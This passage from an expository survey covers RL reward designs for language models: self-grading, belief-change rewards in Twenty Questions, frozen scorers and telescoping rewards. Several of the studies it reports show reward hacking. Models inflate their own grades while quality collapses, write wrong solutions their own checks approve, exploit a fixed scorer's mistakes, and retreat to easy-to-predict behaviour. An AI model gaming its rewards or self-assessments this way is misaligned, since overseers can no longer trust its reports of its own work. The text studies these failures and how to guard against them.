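When a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, work that deserves 0.2 earns 0.2 if the model grades it honestly and 1 if the model gives it the top grade. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories in one sentence. They included two comparison conditions, one in which the model graded itself but was rewarded only according to an outside measure of accuracy, and one without self-grading.

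The effect was strongest for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, they rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the copy that did not grade itself. Training gave the summary the same credit as the grade that followed it, so a poor summary followed by a high grade also became more likely. This may be why quality suffered. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but its accuracy stayed at 0.75.

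The reward accounts for only part of the inflation. In summarization, grades exceeded measured quality by 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. Quality was measured by how closely the wording matched a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence.

This kind of inflation doesn't require the model to want high grades. The grades vary by chance from one attempt to the next, and training makes the higher ones more common. The simple actor that first edited its own predictor by chance learned in the same way, but here the model only has to write a larger number. To show that high grades were a goal for the model, an experimenter would have to test whether it would find new ways to get them or give up something else for them, as the pigeons gave up food. None of the experiments described here tested this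 for confidence, grades or good news. They also aren't evidence of pleasure, because the update rule explains the rise without it.

Self-grading works better when a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution may take many attempts to find but only one calculation to check. The model proposed solutions, judged whether each was correct and was rewarded according to its own judgments. After about 200 updates, those judgments became less reliable as the model began to produce wrong solutions that passed its own checks. They then recovered, and the model's accuracy kept improving. The accuracy of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

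In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on its own answers to questions about its solutions. After long training, it learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve, and its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the right answer in just 1% of the prompts prevented this.

### A rise in belief

The reward closest to a prediction error is one for a *change* in belief. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which a player has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the experimenters measured the probability b that the model gave to the secret word, which they knew and the model did not. The reward for each question was

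r = result of the game + λ × max(log b(new) − log b(old), 0) − penalties

The penalties discouraged long games, repeated questions and badly formed ones. The weight λ was 0.1 in the best runs.

The table shows how often two sizes of Qwen model found the word. The comparison method used the result of the game and a penalty for long games, but no reward for belief.

| Model | Before this training | Without the belief reward | With the belief reward |
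|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13% | 24% | 34% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a model more than a hundred times larger, scored 14%. The trained models also did better than the comparison models on tasks they had not been trained on, which were guessing cities, solving murder mysteries and diagnosing customers' problems.

Unlike a reward for good news, this reward depends on how much a reply raises the probability of the true word. Suppose four words are equally likely and either answer to a yes-or-no question would rule out two of them. Either way, the probability of the true word rises from 25% to 50%, and the model gains log 2, or 0.69. On average, a calibrated learner can expect news to raise the probability it gives to the truth, even though it can't expect news to raise its prediction of reward. A reply that rules out the model's favourite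 guess earns as much as one that supports it, if both leave the same number of words. The method is therefore closer to Berlyne's idea that animals value information because it reduces uncertainty.

The max in the formula means that falls in belief don't reduce the reward. If b goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10% and up to 20% again, the two rises earn 1.39, although the overall change would earn only 0.69. A model could in principle gain reward by wavering, as the bicycle program did by riding in circles. Auzina and colleagues nevertheless found that training went worse when falls counted, because some were large enough to outweigh the result of the game. The penalties and the limit of 20 questions leave little room for wavering. Training still collapsed when λ, the weight on belief, was 0.5 or more.

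Other methods also reward belief in an answer that the experimenters know. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards a model for each piece of evidence it reads, according to how much the evidence raises the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the right answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses a similar reward, but takes the probabilities from the model it is training. Both also reward the final answer.

A simpler design rewards the level of belief at the end of the model's reasoning:

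r = p(right answer | question and reasoning)

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a reward equal to the probability the model gives the right answer is the same, on average, as the reward from letting the model answer and checking whether it was right. The model learns almost nothing from this reward when the right answer starts out very unlikely. Raising the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand adds only 0.000009 to the reward, whereas a reward based on the natural logarithm of the probability would rise by 2.3.

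Auzina and colleagues hope that models with better-calibrated beliefs will eventually be able to train without outside verification. The results for confidence and agreement give reason for doubt, because in those cases training guided by the model's confidence also makes that confidence less reliable.

### Known answers, frozen scorers and telescoping rewards

Fixing the correct answer in advance seems to matter most, because a model then can't earn more reward just by becoming surer of a mistake. The number puzzle shows that a reliable way to check answers can replace a stored answer.

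Freezing the predictor is a weaker safeguard. Zhao and colleagues tried scoring self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. When the scorer changed along with the model, the model did not learn this trick. A fixed scorer can't drift towards false confidence, but its mistakes also stay fixed, and the model can learn to exploit them, much as an actor learns to choose actions its critic overrates. A scorer that changes with the model may avoid this trick but still drift, as the later collapses reported by He and colleagues suggest.

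A telescoping reward, in which later falls cancel earlier rises, isn't necessarily safe either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a two-token example in which a potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The rewards of +1 and −1 sum to zero, but if each token is credited only with its own reward, training still encourages the first token and discourages the second. The simple actor from the first section has the same weakness.

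Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly this can go. The experiments used language models as agents, mainly in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction Φ between 0 and 1 against what actually happened. The extra reward was

r = λ(Φ(now) − Φ(before))

With λ at 0.1, these rewards could add up to at most 0.1 over a whole game, while completing the task earned 10. But all eleven runs that kept this reward under standard GRPO collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

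The cause was the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the success rewards are the same, and most of the remaining variation can come from the tiny rewards for prediction. Suppose four steps earn 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. Dividing by their standard deviation gives credits of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If λ is ten times smaller, the credits are the same. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agent's final success rate was 1% or less each time.

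Leaving out the division raised success to 51.6%, about the same as the 52.6% that an agent reached with no reward for prediction. The prediction reward therefore no longer lowered success, but it didn't improve it either. Agents that had already collapsed did not recover, even when Wang removed the division or phased out the prediction reward.

Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, these agents became more accurate by keeping to situations that were easy to predict. They were not seeking good news. Their predictions were checked against real observations, so an outside check is not enough if an agent can choose easier things to predict. In Twenty Questions, the model cannot switch to an easier word because the secret word stays the same whatever it asks.

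Two recent designs limit how much a model's beliefs can affect its reward. *Tev* (2026) measures progress on long computer tasks from the state of the agent's files, so the agent's opinion of its progress doesn't affect the reward. A failed attempt can earn up to λ for partial progress, while a completed task earns 1 + λ.

*AgentOPSD* (2026) keeps a running estimate of whether the agent will succeed and uses changes in that belief to divide the credit for the final result among the agent's steps. It consistently outperformed standard GRPO on ALFWorld with models of two sizes. If the shares always add up to the credit for the result, an unjustified rise in the estimate can put credit on the wrong step but can't increase the total.
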